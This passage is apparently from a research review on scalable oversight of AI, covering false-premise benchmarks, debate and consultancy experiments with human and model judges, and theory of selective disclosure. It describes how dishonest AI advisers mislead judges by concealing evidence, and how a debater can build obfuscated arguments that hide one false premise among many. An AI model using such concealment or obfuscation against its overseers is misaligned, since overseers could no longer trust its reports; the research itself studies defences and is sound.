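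Complete records make premise checking much more reliable. *SoK* describes VeriFin, which compares financial claims with filed data and uses a solver for the arithmetic. VeriFin accepted none of 600 incorrect claims, while rival systems accepted between 6 and 92.

### True premises that checkers reject

Most premise checkers have no such records, and they misjudge many true premises. *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (Wang, Shwartz and Gonen, 2026) tested models on statements that questions take for granted. The models had to call each statement true or false. The table shows the results for Google's Gemini 3 Flash without extended reasoning.

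| Statements | Evidence provided | False statements rejected | True statements accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| About cancer | None | 93% | 33% |
| About cancer | Four passages | 95% | 27% |
| About cancer | Web search | 96% | 31% |
| Simple facts | None | 92% | 74% |
| Simple facts | Four passages | 95% | 68% |
| Simple facts | Web search | 94% | 76% |

The model caught nearly all the false statements, but it also rejected at least about a quarter of the true simple facts and at least two-thirds of the true statements about cancer. Wang and colleagues conclude that the checkers reject whatever they can't prove. Extended reasoning made Gemini accept fewer true statements in every setting, though the difference was tiny in one. The model might avoid some of these errors if it could answer "unsettled".

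A checker like this would be hard to use on a whole argument. Suppose an honest argument has five true premises, all simple facts, and the checker accepts each with probability 0.763, its rate with web search. If its errors are independent, it accepts all five with probability 0.763⁵, or about 26%, so it would object to the honest argument about three times out of four.

The value of an objection also depends on how common false premises are. Wang and colleagues read 100 real questions that people had asked chatbots and found a false premise in about 13. If 13 of every 100 premises in arguments were false, the checker would flag about 12 of them, along with 21 of the 87 true ones, so nearly two-thirds of its flags would be wrong. Wang and colleagues found a similar problem when models answered whole questions. At a realistic rate of false premises, methods designed to catch them gave worse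 results overall than simply asking the question.

### Questions that take a falsehood for granted

A model may notice a false premise in a question without a separate checker. *MultiHoax* (Shafiei, Saffari and Moosavi, 2025) tested six models on 700 questions whose false premises take more than one step to detect. One question asks which of two German football teams has the larger stadium "among clubs that have won the FIFA World Cup", although only national teams can win it. Each question had three plausible answers and the option "I do not know", which was always correct.

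In February 2025, the best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, chose "I do not know" 46% of the time. GPT-4o did so 23% of the time, slightly less often than random guessing would. Shafiei and colleagues then asked whether the model had chosen this option because it lacked knowledge or because it had noticed false information. Gemini 2.0 Pro had the best score for noticing false information, at 26%.

That 26% is probably a share of the "I do not know" answers rather than of all 700 questions, because GPT-4o scored higher on the follow-up (25%) than on the original task (23%). If so, Claude, which scored 23% on the follow-up, identified the false premise in about 11% of all questions, and Gemini in about 8%.

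*RuozhiBench* (Zhai, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 models on 677 trick questions from a Chinese internet forum. The best model, Claude 3 Haiku, scored 62 out of 100, while people scored above 90. The average score was 43.9 for questions labelled as logical errors and 44.2 for those with erroneous assumptions. Comparisons of bad inferences with false premises seem rare, and this one is imprecise because most questions had more than one label. One question labelled as a logical error asks why a laptop's fan is still noisy after its owner has muted the sound. Under the coding rule, its fault is the false premise that the mute button silences the fan. The models that graded the answers sometimes missed the trick even when given an explanation of it.

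Newer models do better on BullshitBench, a 2026 test whose current version has 100 nonsensical questions. The Stack's *Claude is much better at calling bull on nonsense prompts* reports that models from every company accepted nonsense at least half the time before the third quarter of 2025. Late that year, Claude models began to push back more than 70% of the time. According to Arena, which ranks AI models, the Claude 4.5 and 4.6 series far outperform all others, and extended reasoning made most other model families worse at detecting nonsense. Three models, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, grade the answers as a panel, according to Steel, which keeps a leaderboard for the test.

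BullshitBench and MultiHoax both reward a model for objecting, and neither includes sound questions, so a model loses no points for objecting too often. Gemini 3 Flash rejected many true statements, so high scores on such tests don't show that a model would make a good premise checker.

Other models still accept false premises readily. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) reports that one model built to run on a personal device invented answers to 69% of 110 questions with false premises, at least 42 percentage points more than comparable small models.

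A model's confidence is little help in detecting false premises. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) tested five models on real questions from Reddit. Given one sound question and one with a false premise, a detector based on a model's confidence would pick out the one with the false premise 50% to 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

### Factual and logical errors in a moot court

Few experiments test whether models detect false premises and bad inferences in the same kind of argument. Zhang, Nadeem and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI-Assisted Moot Courts* while building a tool to help lawyers rehearse for US Supreme Court hearings. They had GPT-4o write 176 replies by an advocate, each containing one of ten types of flaw, and reviewed them all by hand. A language model playing a justice responded to each reply, and another model checked whether the response challenged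 the flaw.

Two of the ten types are false premises, namely claims that contradict the known facts and misstatements of the law. Six are mostly faults of inference:

- mistaking correlation for causation
- confusing necessary and sufficient conditions
- drawing a false analogy
- generalising from a poor sample
- offering a false choice between two options
- confusing percentages with absolute numbers.

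In the remaining two, the advocate ignores the justice's question or answers a different one.

The best simulated justices caught more than 80% of the flaws in seven of the ten types, but they all struggled with poor samples and confused numbers. If those were two of the three types below 80%, only one other type fell below it, so the best models must have caught more than 80% of at least one kind of factual error. This suggests that false premises are not always harder to detect than bad inferences.

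However, these false premises were unusually easy to catch. Some contradicted facts the model had been given, and Gemini 2.5 Pro often recognised others from memory. Memory is much less useful for an invented trial of an obscure drug. Each type also had only about 18 examples, so one example could change a detection rate by nearly 6 percentage points. And because every reply contained a flaw, Zhang and colleagues couldn't measure how often the models would object to a sound argument. The models caught more flaws when told to point out even the smallest logical error, but that instruction might also produce more false alarms.

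A tool for searching the case files helped Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o catch misstatements of the law, but adding web search did not reliably improve detection of any type of error. Sometimes a model claimed to have read a statute when the search results didn't contain the relevant text. A premise checker that does this introduces a new false premise, so the judge needs to see the passage each verdict is based on.

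### Searching for missing evidence

Every simulated justice struggled with the poor-sample flaw, which resembles the argument that cites three favourable drug trials. A premise checker can check whether those trials took place by searching for them. To find the other seven, it has to look for a complete list of trials, even though the argument never mentions how many there were. A search for "trials favouring this drug" might return only the three that the adviser cited. The checker must then decide whether the missing results, taken together, would change the verdict.

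Models struggle to identify omissions even when they don't need to search. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) tested three Qwen2.5 models on lists of acceptable answers to 240 vocabulary questions. One version of each list had two wrong answers added, and another had two correct answers removed. The models caught 71% to 86% of the wrong answers, but the two smaller models restored only 10% and 15% of the missing correct answers. The largest restored 37.5%, but it also added an average of 5.5 unsupported answers to each list that was already complete. A premise checker that did the same would make the seven missing trials hard to pick out from the false omissions it reported.

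*AbsenceBench* (2025) made the task easier still by showing models a document beside a copy with parts deleted. The models did poorly at identifying the deleted text, although a simple program could have found it. These models are old now, and the test doesn't cover missing evidence, which a checker has to find without an original to compare against.

Research on misleading omissions is mostly about news, where another text often contains the omitted fact. *What's Left Unsaid?* (2026) compares previews of news stories with the full articles and finds that missing background is the main reason previews mislead. *Reasoning About the Unsaid* (2025) presents OmiGraph, which links an article to related coverage and uses a language model to infer the intent behind each omission. The system in *Latent Causal Void* (2026) states the missing fact in a sentence, which is more useful to a judge because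 it can be checked.

In tests reported in *RCMN* (2026), models saw a claim and its context but not the wider evidence. They could often identify the writer's intent and how readers would probably interpret the message, but they were much less reliable at explaining how it misled when that depended on omitted information.

*Integrating Causal Reasoning into Automated Fact-Checking* (2025) proposes comparing the pieces of evidence collected for a claim and flagging possible cherry-picking when they conflict. This test could get the answer backwards if the adviser supplied the evidence. Three favourable trials picked from ten would pass because they agree with one another, while an honest summary of all ten would include conflicting results and might be flagged. The comparison is more useful when the checker has gathered the evidence independently.

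Splitting an argument into claims makes omissions harder to notice, because it leaves a separate true statement about each of the three trials. *SoK* points out that splitting a text can preserve its truth but lose what it implies. The checker should therefore keep the original argument, ask what a reader would infer from it (for example, that the other trials were also favourable), and check that inference as if the adviser had stated it.

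### How repeated checks reduce error

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* calculates how much several imperfect checks can achieve together. A person questions a language model about one fixed claim, rejects the claim if it fails any check, and accepts it after enough passes. The calculation uses two main quantities:

- *q* is an upper limit on how often a false claim passes a check that the person carries out correctly, however the model answers.
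- *c* is a lower limit on how often the person carries out a check correctly, so the person makes a mistake at most 1 − *c* of the time.

A false claim fails whenever the person does the check correctly and the check exposes the falsehood, which happens with probability at least *c*(1 − *q*). Even if the claim passes in all other cases, its chance of passing one check is at most 1 − *c*(1 − *q*), and its chance of passing *n* checks is at most (1 − *c*(1 − *q*))ⁿ. The checks don't have to be independent, but the limits must hold in every round, whatever happened in earlier rounds.

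A true claim also has to pass every check. If the model gives an adequate answer with probability at least *a*, a true claim passes all *n* checks with probability at least (*ac*)ⁿ. Adding checks therefore protects against false claims but raises the risk of rejecting true ones.

In the paper's numerical case, the claim is that a model's output is the product of two 20-by-20 tables of numbers. The person tests the result with a random string of zeros and ones instead of redoing the whole multiplication. A wrong result passes at most half the time, so *q* is 0.5. The paper assumes that *a* is 0.99 and that the person has a fixed amount of effort to divide among the checks. With five checks, *c* averages about 0.9915. A false claim then passes one check with probability at most 1 − 0.9915 × 0.5, or 0.504, and all five with probability at most 0.504⁵, or about 3.3%. A true claim passes all five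 with probability at least (0.99 × 0.9915)⁵, or about 91.1%.

| Number of checks | Highest chance of accepting a false claim | Lowest chance of accepting a true claim |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6.5% | 92.9% |
| 5 | 3.3% | 91.1% |
| 6 | 1.7% | 86.6% |

If the person wants to accept at most 5% of false claims and at least 90% of true ones, five is the only number of checks that guarantees both. With six, the person can put less effort into each check, so *c* falls as well. Redoing the whole multiplication once would expose any error if done perfectly, but the paper assumes the person succeeds only 93.8% of the time, which leaves up to a 6.2% chance of accepting a false claim. These values of *a* and *c* are illustrative, since nobody has measured how reliably people do such checks.

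The method works well here because an error anywhere in the table has at least a 50% chance of showing up in each check. A false premise usually affects only one part of an argument, so a random check can easily miss it. The paper's conference schedule example has the same problem. If one of 100 requirements fails, checking one at random has a 1% chance of finding it. With *c* at 0.9, the person would need 332 passes to limit false acceptance to 5%, and would almost certainly make a mistake in that many checks even if the schedule were perfect. Checking all 100 requirements once would be better. Likewise, a judge with a ten-premise argument should check every premise rather than a random sample.

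Random checks also require a complete list to draw from. A judge who draws at random from the three trials the adviser cited will never reach the other seven.

### Wrong, shared and private evidence

A passed check shows only that the claim matches the source. The source may be wrong, as *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* acknowledges. Even a certified quote guarantees only that the words appear in the source.

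Several sources may also share one error. Suppose three newspapers report a trial, all relying on the same mistaken press release. Once the false claim has passed a check against one newspaper, it is certain to pass the others, so *q* is 1 for the second and third checks, and they add no protection. To get more evidence, the checker has to compare the claim with the trial's own records.

Models can share errors too, especially if they come from the same company and learned from similar data. The interactive-proof paper includes simulations in which one model defends an answer and another questions it. These simulations omit the checks that the paper's guarantees depend on. On questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult test, Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned Claude Sonnet 4.6 and accepted 32% of its wrong initial answers and 25% of its right ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro questioned OpenAI's GPT-5.5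 and accepted 37% of its wrong initial answers and 74% of its right ones.

Shared errors might explain this, but Haiku is also a smaller model and may have been unable to judge the answers. On an easier set of science questions, it accepted 15% of Sonnet's wrong initial answers and 67% of the right ones. A fair test would compare checkers of equal ability on the same answers, with some from the adviser's model family and some from another.

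Some evidence is unavailable to every checker. If a drug company never registered or published seven unfavourable trials, no search will find them, and even a careful checker may report that the three published trials are the only ones. If an adviser relies on a confidential document, the checker can only mark the premise as unsettled. The judge then has to depend on what the advisers are willing to reveal.

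## One adviser or two when the judge cannot see the source

A judge who can't look anything up knows only what the advisers choose to show. Michael and colleagues studied this situation using science-fiction stories hidden from the judge. An adviser couldn't pass off an invented passage as a certified quote, but could choose which real passages to show the judge.

### Trained debaters and hidden stories

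The main results come from human advisers. Nineteen people, including 12 undergraduates from New York University's debate team, served as both judges and advisers. The questions were hard. Most people who had only 45 seconds with the story got them wrong, while everyone with unlimited time got them right.

Judges gave a probability for each answer and updated it as the session went on. Their score was the base-2 logarithm of the final probability they gave the correct answer, minus 0.05 for each time they chose to continue. A judge who gave the correct answer a probability of 50% and stopped immediately would score -1. Finishing at 80% after continuing once would score -0.37, and finishing at 5% would score -4.3 or worse. The rule rewards judges for stating their real confidence and for stopping when another round is unlikely to help.

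Judges chose the right answer in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies (p = 0.04). Judges in consultancies saw more of the story, 5.8% on average against 3.5% in debates, but this evidently didn't make up for hearing from only one side. They saw more because their sessions were longer, at 4.0 rounds against 2.7, and because consultants quoted more new text per round than the two debaters together.

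The average score was -0.89 in debate and -1.24 in consultancy. Consultancy judges would have scored higher on average by answering 50% at the start and ending the session there. They scored this low despite being right 74% of the time because the scoring rule penalizes confident mistakes heavily and they tended to be overconfident.

The comparison between debate and consultancy wasn't a clean randomised trial. Michael and colleagues collected debates from February to August 2023 but developed the consultancy format only in June, and the mix of participants changed over those months.

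### Thirteen errors out of 25

Michael and colleagues reviewed every session with human advisers in which the judge chose wrongly, and labelled each error with one or more reasons. They report that in 52% of the consultancy errors, the judge couldn't extract key evidence from a dishonest consultant. That is only about 13 cases, because a 26% error rate in 96 consultancies makes about 25 errors. The table converts the main percentages into counts in the same way.

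| Reason for the error | Consultancy (25 errors) | Debate (24 errors) |
|---|---|---|
| Judge couldn't extract key evidence from a dishonest consultant | 13 | Not applicable |
| Honest adviser didn't present important evidence | 5 | 11 |
| Judge missed a clear argument by the honest adviser | 5 | 9 |
| Dishonest adviser played on the judge's false intuition | 6 | 7 |
| Judge stopped after one round | 2 | 6 |
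| Advisers didn't respond to each other | 0 | 5 |

With so few errors, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 33% to 70%. But 52% understates how much concealment mattered when the consultant was dishonest. Dishonest consultants deceived their judges 40% of the time. If they made up half of the 96, they caused about 19 of the 25 errors, and the 13 errors involving concealment are about two-thirds of those.

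This is the best direct evidence in the report that selective premises mislead judges. The labels don't allow a comparison with bad inference, because none of them covers an argument whose conclusion doesn't follow. When an adviser played on a false intuition, the error could involve a bad inference, a false premise or neither. The labels also don't count false statements by dishonest advisers, although certified quotes could fill only a third of a consultant's message and nothing prevented the rest from misdescribing the story.

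### Dishonest GPT-4 was easier to judge than honest GPT-4

Michael and colleagues also used GPT-4 as the adviser, still with human judges. The judges were right 78% of the time in debate and 80% in consultancy, a difference well within chance. Oddly, judges in consultancy were right more often when GPT-4 argued for the wrong answer (87%) than when it argued for the right one (74%).

If half of the 76 consultancies were dishonest, judges were right in about 33 of 38 dishonest sessions and 28 of 38 honest ones, a gap of only about five judgements. Michael and colleagues suggest that a badly executed lie exposes a dishonest adviser, whereas a judge who catches no lie may still doubt an honest one.

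GPT-4 also used evidence poorly. As a consultant, it quoted 169 characters of new text per round, compared with 402 for people, and 26% of what it quoted repeated earlier quotes. Because it selected so little evidence, it can't have been very good at selecting it misleadingly. The clearest evidence on selection therefore comes from people, most of them practised debaters, and we can't assume that the 52% applies to a language model.

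### Stronger model advisers

Later models did mislead judges in this way. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* used the same kind of hidden stories, with a tool that marked quotes as verified. The adviser, GPT-4-Turbo, drafted 16 arguments at each turn and submitted the one a model rated most persuasive. Human judges were right 88% of the time in debate and 78% in consultancy, compared with 60% when they saw only the question and the two answers.

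Khan and colleagues read the transcripts of all the human judges' errors. In consultancy, judges most often erred because they failed to get key quotes from a consultant who was defending the wrong answer. The most common cause in debate was that the correct debater made a weak case, usually by choosing poor quotes. Michael and colleagues found much the same two failures with human debaters and consultants, although in Khan and colleagues' study GPT-4-Turbo was following an instruction to defend its assigned answer.

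Making the advisers more persuasive raised the accuracy of language-model judges in debate but lowered it in consultancy, where selecting for persuasive arguments helped consultants defending wrong answers more than those defending right ones. Khan and colleagues suspect that earlier training had already made the models good at defending true answers, so most of the room for improvement was in defending false ones.

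*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* extended the comparison to three tasks with an article hidden from the judge, using Gemini 1.5 Pro as the adviser and equally capable or weaker models as judges. Debate again beat consultancy, although the weakest judge did no better with a debate than with neither the article nor an adviser. Every judge did best when it read the article itself, which is a good reason to give judges the source instead of advisers when it is short enough.

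### Why the second adviser helps

A second adviser brings a second selection of evidence and can also rebut the first adviser's case. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, separated these effects. They trained a small Llama 3 model to argue about hidden stories, and a version of GPT-4-Turbo judged the results in four formats:

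| What the judge works from | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One consultant, assigned the right answer half the time | 68% |
| Two opposing consultants, judged separately and then averaged | 72% |
| Two opposing consultants, read side by side | 75% |
| A debate, in which each side reads the other's opening and replies | 77% |

Debate beat the lone consultant by 9 points, and by 7 points when neither adviser had seen the other's argument. Single-round debates, which leave no opportunity to reply, produced verdicts as accurate as two-round debates. With these models, the judge benefited mostly from seeing the evidence for both answers, and hardly at all from rebuttal. But an 8-billion-parameter model may just be bad at rebuttal. In the human debates, lack of engagement between the advisers contributed to 5 of the 24 errors, which suggests that rebuttal can matter when the debaters are good at it.

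Training also changed how much evidence the models showed. By the end, debaters quoted 96% more words from the story than at the start. Consultants quoted 70% fewer, though that trend was barely significant, and 98% of the quoted material in their second speech repeated the first. Arnesen and colleagues rewarded both for convincing the judge, but the models learned to do it by showing more of the source only when they had an opponent.

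These hidden-source results all come from models that are now old. Two experiments from 2026 used newer models but hid nothing from the judge. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) point out in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that debate's advantage over consultancy shrinks when the judge can read the passage, so some of that advantage must come from retrieving evidence rather than from better checking. They tested programming problems and visual logic puzzles, where the judge sees everything and must decide whether a proposed solution is correct.

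A critic still helped in three of the five pairings of adviser and judge. When Claude Opus 4.5 judged Claude Opus 4.6 on the puzzles, adding a critic raised a combined score for recognising right and wrong solutions by 15.7 points, mostly because the judge got better at recognising wrong ones. The critic's first statement produced almost all of the benefit, and further rounds added nothing measurable. In the two pairings where the critic didn't help, it was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones.

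Carro and colleagues found that debates between copies of Claude Opus 4.5 raised human accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy changed it little (51.3% before and 48.8% after). Their advisers could not offer certified quotes. Both experiments therefore suggest that a second adviser can help for reasons other than retrieval, but neither measures how well current models conceal evidence that only they can see.

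### Consultancy as a baseline

Debate easily outperforms a single consultant who is wrong half the time. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) argues that this usual result amounts to showing that judges do better when they hear both sides than when, half the time, they hear only the wrong one. The paper also objects to evaluating a protocol by the judge's accuracy. Current models mostly tell the truth when they can choose their answer, so a judge who believed everything would be very accurate while providing no oversight.

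Their alternative measures how much an adviser gains by being truthful. It is the logarithm of the probability that the judge gives the true answer when the adviser argues for it, minus the logarithm of the probability that the judge gives the false answer when the adviser argues for that. If these probabilities are 0.8 and 0.6, the result is about 0.29. In a small test on 100 school mathematics problems, where the adviser had a calculator and the judge did not, debate scored highest and consultancy scored below a judge who heard no adviser.

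The objection is right about open-ended use but is weaker against the experiments with hidden stories. Suppose we measure the reward for honesty as how often an honest adviser convinces the judge minus how often a dishonest one does. When the adviser is honest exactly half the time, this difference is 2*A* − 1 in both consultancy and debate, where *A* is the judge's accuracy. In the human sessions of Michael and colleagues' experiment, it is about 48 percentage points for consultancy and 68 for debate, so the reward for honesty is still higher in debate. The fairer objection is that the judge in consultancy hears only one side, but Arnesen and colleagues largely address this by using paired consultants.

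Kenton and colleagues also looked at what happens when the adviser is usually right. They kept only the sessions in which Gemini 1.5 Pro defended the answer it would have chosen itself, which was correct for 88% of the hidden-article questions. In these sessions, judges were more accurate overall with a lone consultant than with a debate. But they were much worse at noticing when the consultant was wrong, and oversight is meant to catch those cases.

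People have the same difficulty even when they can do their own research. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, gave 106 freelancers 48 questions each on law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban. Each person saw an answer from GPT-4, knew that such answers were right "most of the time, but not all of the time", and then researched the question online for about 20 minutes. Half also received a list, written by GPT-4, of things to look up.

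GPT-4's answers were right 75% of the time. The participants' final answers were right 74% of the time without the list and 73% with it, so they would have done at least as well by accepting every GPT-4 answer without research. On average, they became more confident in GPT-4's answer after researching it, even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues suspect that people grew more confident whenever they found support for any one of its claims. If so, checking premises one at a time is unlikely to protect a judge from a misleading adviser who uses several true ones.

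In a separate study with 192 people and an older model, half of the participants first read arguments for both answers. This didn't significantly improve their accuracy overall, but they did better on the questions that the model had got wrong. Recchia and colleagues hadn't planned that comparison, so the result needs repeating, though it agrees with what Kenton and colleagues found with model judges.

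### When silence counts against the adviser

A judge who can't see the missing evidence may still be able to infer it. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately analysed sellers who know the quality of what they are selling. These sellers can prove any true claim and can't get away with a false one, but they may keep quiet. Grossman and Milgrom showed that keeping quiet needn't protect a seller, because buyers can reason that a seller with good news would have shared it.

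Suppose an adviser has the results of all ten drug trials and wants the judge to believe that the drug works. The judge knows that there were ten. An adviser with ten favourable results would show them all, so a judge who sees only nine can infer that the tenth was unfavourable. An adviser with nine favourable results therefore has no reason to show fewer, and a judge who sees eight can infer that the other two were unfavourable. The same reasoning, which economists call unravelling, continues down to three. A judge who sees three favourable trials infers that the other seven were unfavourable and arrives at about 4%, the figure the full record supports, instead of the 84% a trusting judge would reach.

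This works only if the judge knows what evidence exists. A judge who has never heard of the other seven trials cannot infer anything from an adviser's failure to mention them. The judges of the hidden stories were in between, since they knew the consultant had the whole story but not what was in it.

An honest adviser must also be able to prove that nothing is missing. If the evidence is ten trials, the adviser can show all ten. But a few hundred characters of quotes from a story can't prove that the rest of the story contains no contrary passage. Honest and dishonest advisers will both fail to provide this proof, so the judge learns little from the failure.

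The judge also has to be sure that the adviser has found the evidence. Suppose a product has had one further test, the result is equally likely to be good or bad, and the adviser has seen it with probability *r*. The adviser shows a good result and hides a bad one. If the adviser is silent, the probability that the result was bad is 0.5/(0.5 + 0.5(1 − *r*)), or 1/(2 − *r*). That is 100% if *r* is 1, 83% if *r* is 0.8, and 67% if *r* is 0.5. Silence is therefore less informative when the adviser searches badly. When GPT-4 left most of its quote allowance unused, its judges couldn't easily tell whether it was hiding evidence or was incompetent.

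Finally, the judge has to know which way the adviser is biased. That is clear in consultancy, where the judge can see which answer the consultant is defending. It is much less clear with an ordinary chatbot, which may have no bias, or one the user doesn't suspect. Even a judge who knows this has to remember to be suspicious, and the trained debaters who played dishonest consultants still succeeded 40% of the time.

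### What opposed interests add

In 1986 Milgrom and John Roberts showed that competition between advisers can substitute for suspicion when a judge believes whatever the presented evidence supports and never considers why it was chosen. Suppose two advisers know all the facts, can prove them, and want opposite verdicts. Any mistaken belief the judge holds then hurts one of the advisers, who will correct it by presenting more evidence.

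In the drug example, the first adviser shows three favourable trials and the trusting judge moves to 84%. The opponent then shows the other seven, and the judge drops to 4%. The judge didn't need to know that there were ten trials, or to draw any conclusion from silence.

Judges in the human debates made errors when these conditions failed. Honest debaters left out important evidence, and some judges missed clear arguments or ended the debate before either side could answer the other.

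Two AI debaters that are copies of one model probably have the same gaps in their knowledge, so if one is unaware of the seven trials, the other may be too. Assigning them opposite answers does not give them different information. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* proves, within its own theoretical model, that a judge who is weak relative to the advisers does better when the advisers try to settle their disagreement than when they compete. The proof assumes that both advisers are reasonably calibrated, meaning that their confidence matches how often they are right. An adviser trying to mislead the judge would have no reason to report its confidence accurately.

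### Debate as a choice of which facts to reveal

Milgrom and Roberts's result also assumes there is time to show everything. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, worked out what happens when there isn't. In their model, called feature debate, the world is a long list of facts and the debaters know all of them. They take turns revealing one fact at a time, up to *N* each. The judge updates correctly on each fact but ignores that the debaters chose which ones to reveal.

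If the answer depends on no more than *N* facts, debate works, because either debater alone can reveal them all. If it depends on one more fact, the judge's final belief can be as wrong as possible. Kovařík and Carey describe several ways this can happen.

Some questions are unfair to one side. Suppose a drug has passed all ten of its required safety checks, the judge initially gives each check a 50% chance of a pass, and each debater can reveal five facts. The honest debater reveals five passes, and the opponent talks about something irrelevant. Five checks remain unknown, so the judge gives the true claim that the drug passed all ten a probability of 0.5⁵, or about 3%.

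Other questions stay open until the end. If the answer depends on whether the number of passed checks is odd or even, one unknown check keeps the judge at 50%. A dishonest debater can also waste the opponent's turns, for example by revealing that a laboratory failed an inspection, which forces the opponent to spend a turn showing that a second laboratory repeated the work.

Debate does better when each fact is a separate piece of evidence for or against the answer, as with the drug trials. Each debater then reveals the strongest facts on their own side, and the judge's remaining error depends on how unequal the unrevealed evidence is. With three facts each, the judge sees three favourable and three unfavourable trials and ends at 40%. With five each, the drug's defender runs out of favourable trials and the judge ends at 14%. The judge needs seven each to reach the correct 4%. A debate that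 is too short can therefore leave the judge far from the correct figure even if both sides argue perfectly and every statement is true.

In the example of the ten safety checks, the judge could avoid being misled by considering what the opponent left out. The opponent could have won immediately by revealing one failed check but talked about something else, so there probably wasn't one. Grossman and Milgrom described the same reasoning from silence. It is much safer with an opponent, because the judge knows that somebody had both the knowledge and the motive to speak up. Human judges may already reason this way. Michael and colleagues suggest that debaters needed fewer quotes than consultants because a claim becomes more credible when the opponent fails to refute it, even without a quote.

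Kovařík and Carey leave lying out of their analysis, assuming that the opponent would point out any lie and that the judge could then check the disputed fact and penalise the liar. That assumption is reasonable when the dispute is about a passage in a story, because the judge can check it against a certified quote, but the judge has no such check on a claim about an unpublished trial.

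## Debate over premises the judge cannot look up

Kovařík and Carey assumed that the judge could check any fact the debaters disagreed about. That is unrealistic when an argument depends on hundreds of trial results or on a subject the judge doesn't understand. The original design for debate deals with this by having the debaters narrow a large disagreement to one claim that the judge can assess.

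### Narrowing a dispute

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) gives the example of two AI debaters, Alice and Bob, advising someone on where to go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali. Alice objects that the person's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that the expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge now only has to decide whether Bob is right about passports, rather than compare everything about the two places. If Alice switches to Hawaii at this point, she loses, because she has conceded that Alaska wasn't the best answer.

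The same method can find one false premise among many. Suppose Alice claims that none of a drug's eight trials reported a death, when in fact the sixth did.

1. Alice supports her claim with two others, that there were no deaths in trials 1 to 4 and none in trials 5 to 8. Bob disputes the second.
2. Alice splits the disputed claim into trials 5 and 6 and trials 7 and 8. Bob disputes the claim about trials 5 and 6.
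3. Alice now makes separate claims about trial 5 and trial 6. Bob disputes the one about trial 6.

The judge reads the report of trial 6, finds the death and rules for Bob. All of Alice's inferences were valid, and the judge found the false premise by reading one report instead of eight. Doubling the number of trials adds one step, so about a thousand trials would take 10 steps and about a million would take 20. Irving and colleagues use the same halving to settle how many prime numbers are below some limit, with the judge testing a single number at the end.

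They also prove that if the debaters have unlimited computing power and argue perfectly, a judge who can check only simple claims can reach the right answer to any problem in a class called PSPACE. A computer can solve these problems with a reasonable amount of memory, but it may need an enormous amount of time. One example is finding perfect play in a board game of limited length.

In the drug example, narrowing the debate tells the judge to check the report of trial 6, which helps only if the judge can see it. Irving and colleagues point out that debating how a coin landed is useless if the judge never sees the coin. Similarly, if the company never published trial 6, Alice will say that nobody died, Bob will say that somebody did, and the judge won't be able to tell who is right.

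A judge may need very few look-ups, though. Irving and colleagues built a game in which two people debate whether a hidden photograph shows a cat or a dog, and each debater may reveal only one pixel. If Alice lies about a pixel's colour, Bob can reveal that pixel and win, so the judge can believe Alice's claim about any pixel Bob doesn't reveal. Irving and colleagues found it extremely difficult to lie in informal play. Likewise, a judge who can open just one trial report might be able to trust what Alice says about all eight, as long as Bob knows what the reports contain.

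### When neither side can find the false premise

Bob may not know which report to open. In *Debate update* (December 2020), Barnes and Christiano described debates between people about physics questions. They found that a dishonest debater can often build a long argument that both sides know is wrong, though neither can find the mistake. They call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

Their simplest example uses elementary logic. Suppose Alice wants to defend a false claim, F. She picks some other claim, A, that is about 50% likely to be true and hard to settle, and argues:

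- A is true.
- If A is true, then F is true.

Since F is false, exactly one of these premises is false. The false premise is the second if A is true and the first if A is false. When Bob asks her to defend A, she picks another uncertain claim, B, and gives two new premises, "If B, then A" and "If the previous premise is true, then A is true." If A is true, both of these are true, and if A is false, exactly one of them is false. She can defend her other original premise in the same way, which gives four premises, only one of which is false. Each further round doubles the number of premises, but still only one is false.

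Every inference in this argument is valid, so a validity checker would pass it no matter how long it was. Its only flaw is one false premise, but a premise checker would have to determine the truth of nearly all the premises to be confident of finding it.

After ten rounds Alice has 1,024 premises. If one is false, a judge who checks 20 at random has about a 2% chance (20/1,024) of finding it. Suppose the judge starts with even odds that the argument is sound and expects a sound argument to pass all 20 checks. An unsound one would pass about 98% of the time, so passing raises the probability that the argument is sound only from 50% to 50.5%. Random checks work much better against an argument that fails only if many of its premises are false. If a tenth of them had to be false, 20 checks would find at least one false premise about 88% of the time (1 − 0.9²⁰).

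Bob can honestly tell the judge, "One of these premises is false, but I don't know which." But a dishonest Bob can say the same about a true argument. Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with a number too large to factor easily. An honest debater uses a mathematical test to show that the number has factors, without finding them. A dishonest debater picks some number X and claims that there are no factors below X and none above it. Each can say that the other's argument contains a mistake they can't locate.

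Barnes and Christiano don't think this trick would work, because the honest debater could explain that factors are hard to find, so failing to find one proves little. They found no comparable way to expose the dishonest argument in their physics debates. Honest arguments there were also long and easy to undermine. Barnes and Christiano wrote out about 30 steps of one, which was less than half of it, and the judge often needed to be at least 99% confident in a step to side with the honest debater. Even that confidence may not be enough. If an argument has 60 independent steps and each is 99% likely to be right, the chance that they all are is only 55%.

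They give examples of obfuscated arguments but no success rate, so we don't know how often the tactic would fool a judge. The hidden flaw in their physics arguments could also be a bad inference, since a step could fail because its answer was wrong or the steps below it didn't support it.

### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, designed debates that an honest debater can win with a realistic amount of computation. These debates avoid the problem by making the debaters write out the complete argument in a form that a person could judge. But this requirement gives up the main advantage of narrowing.

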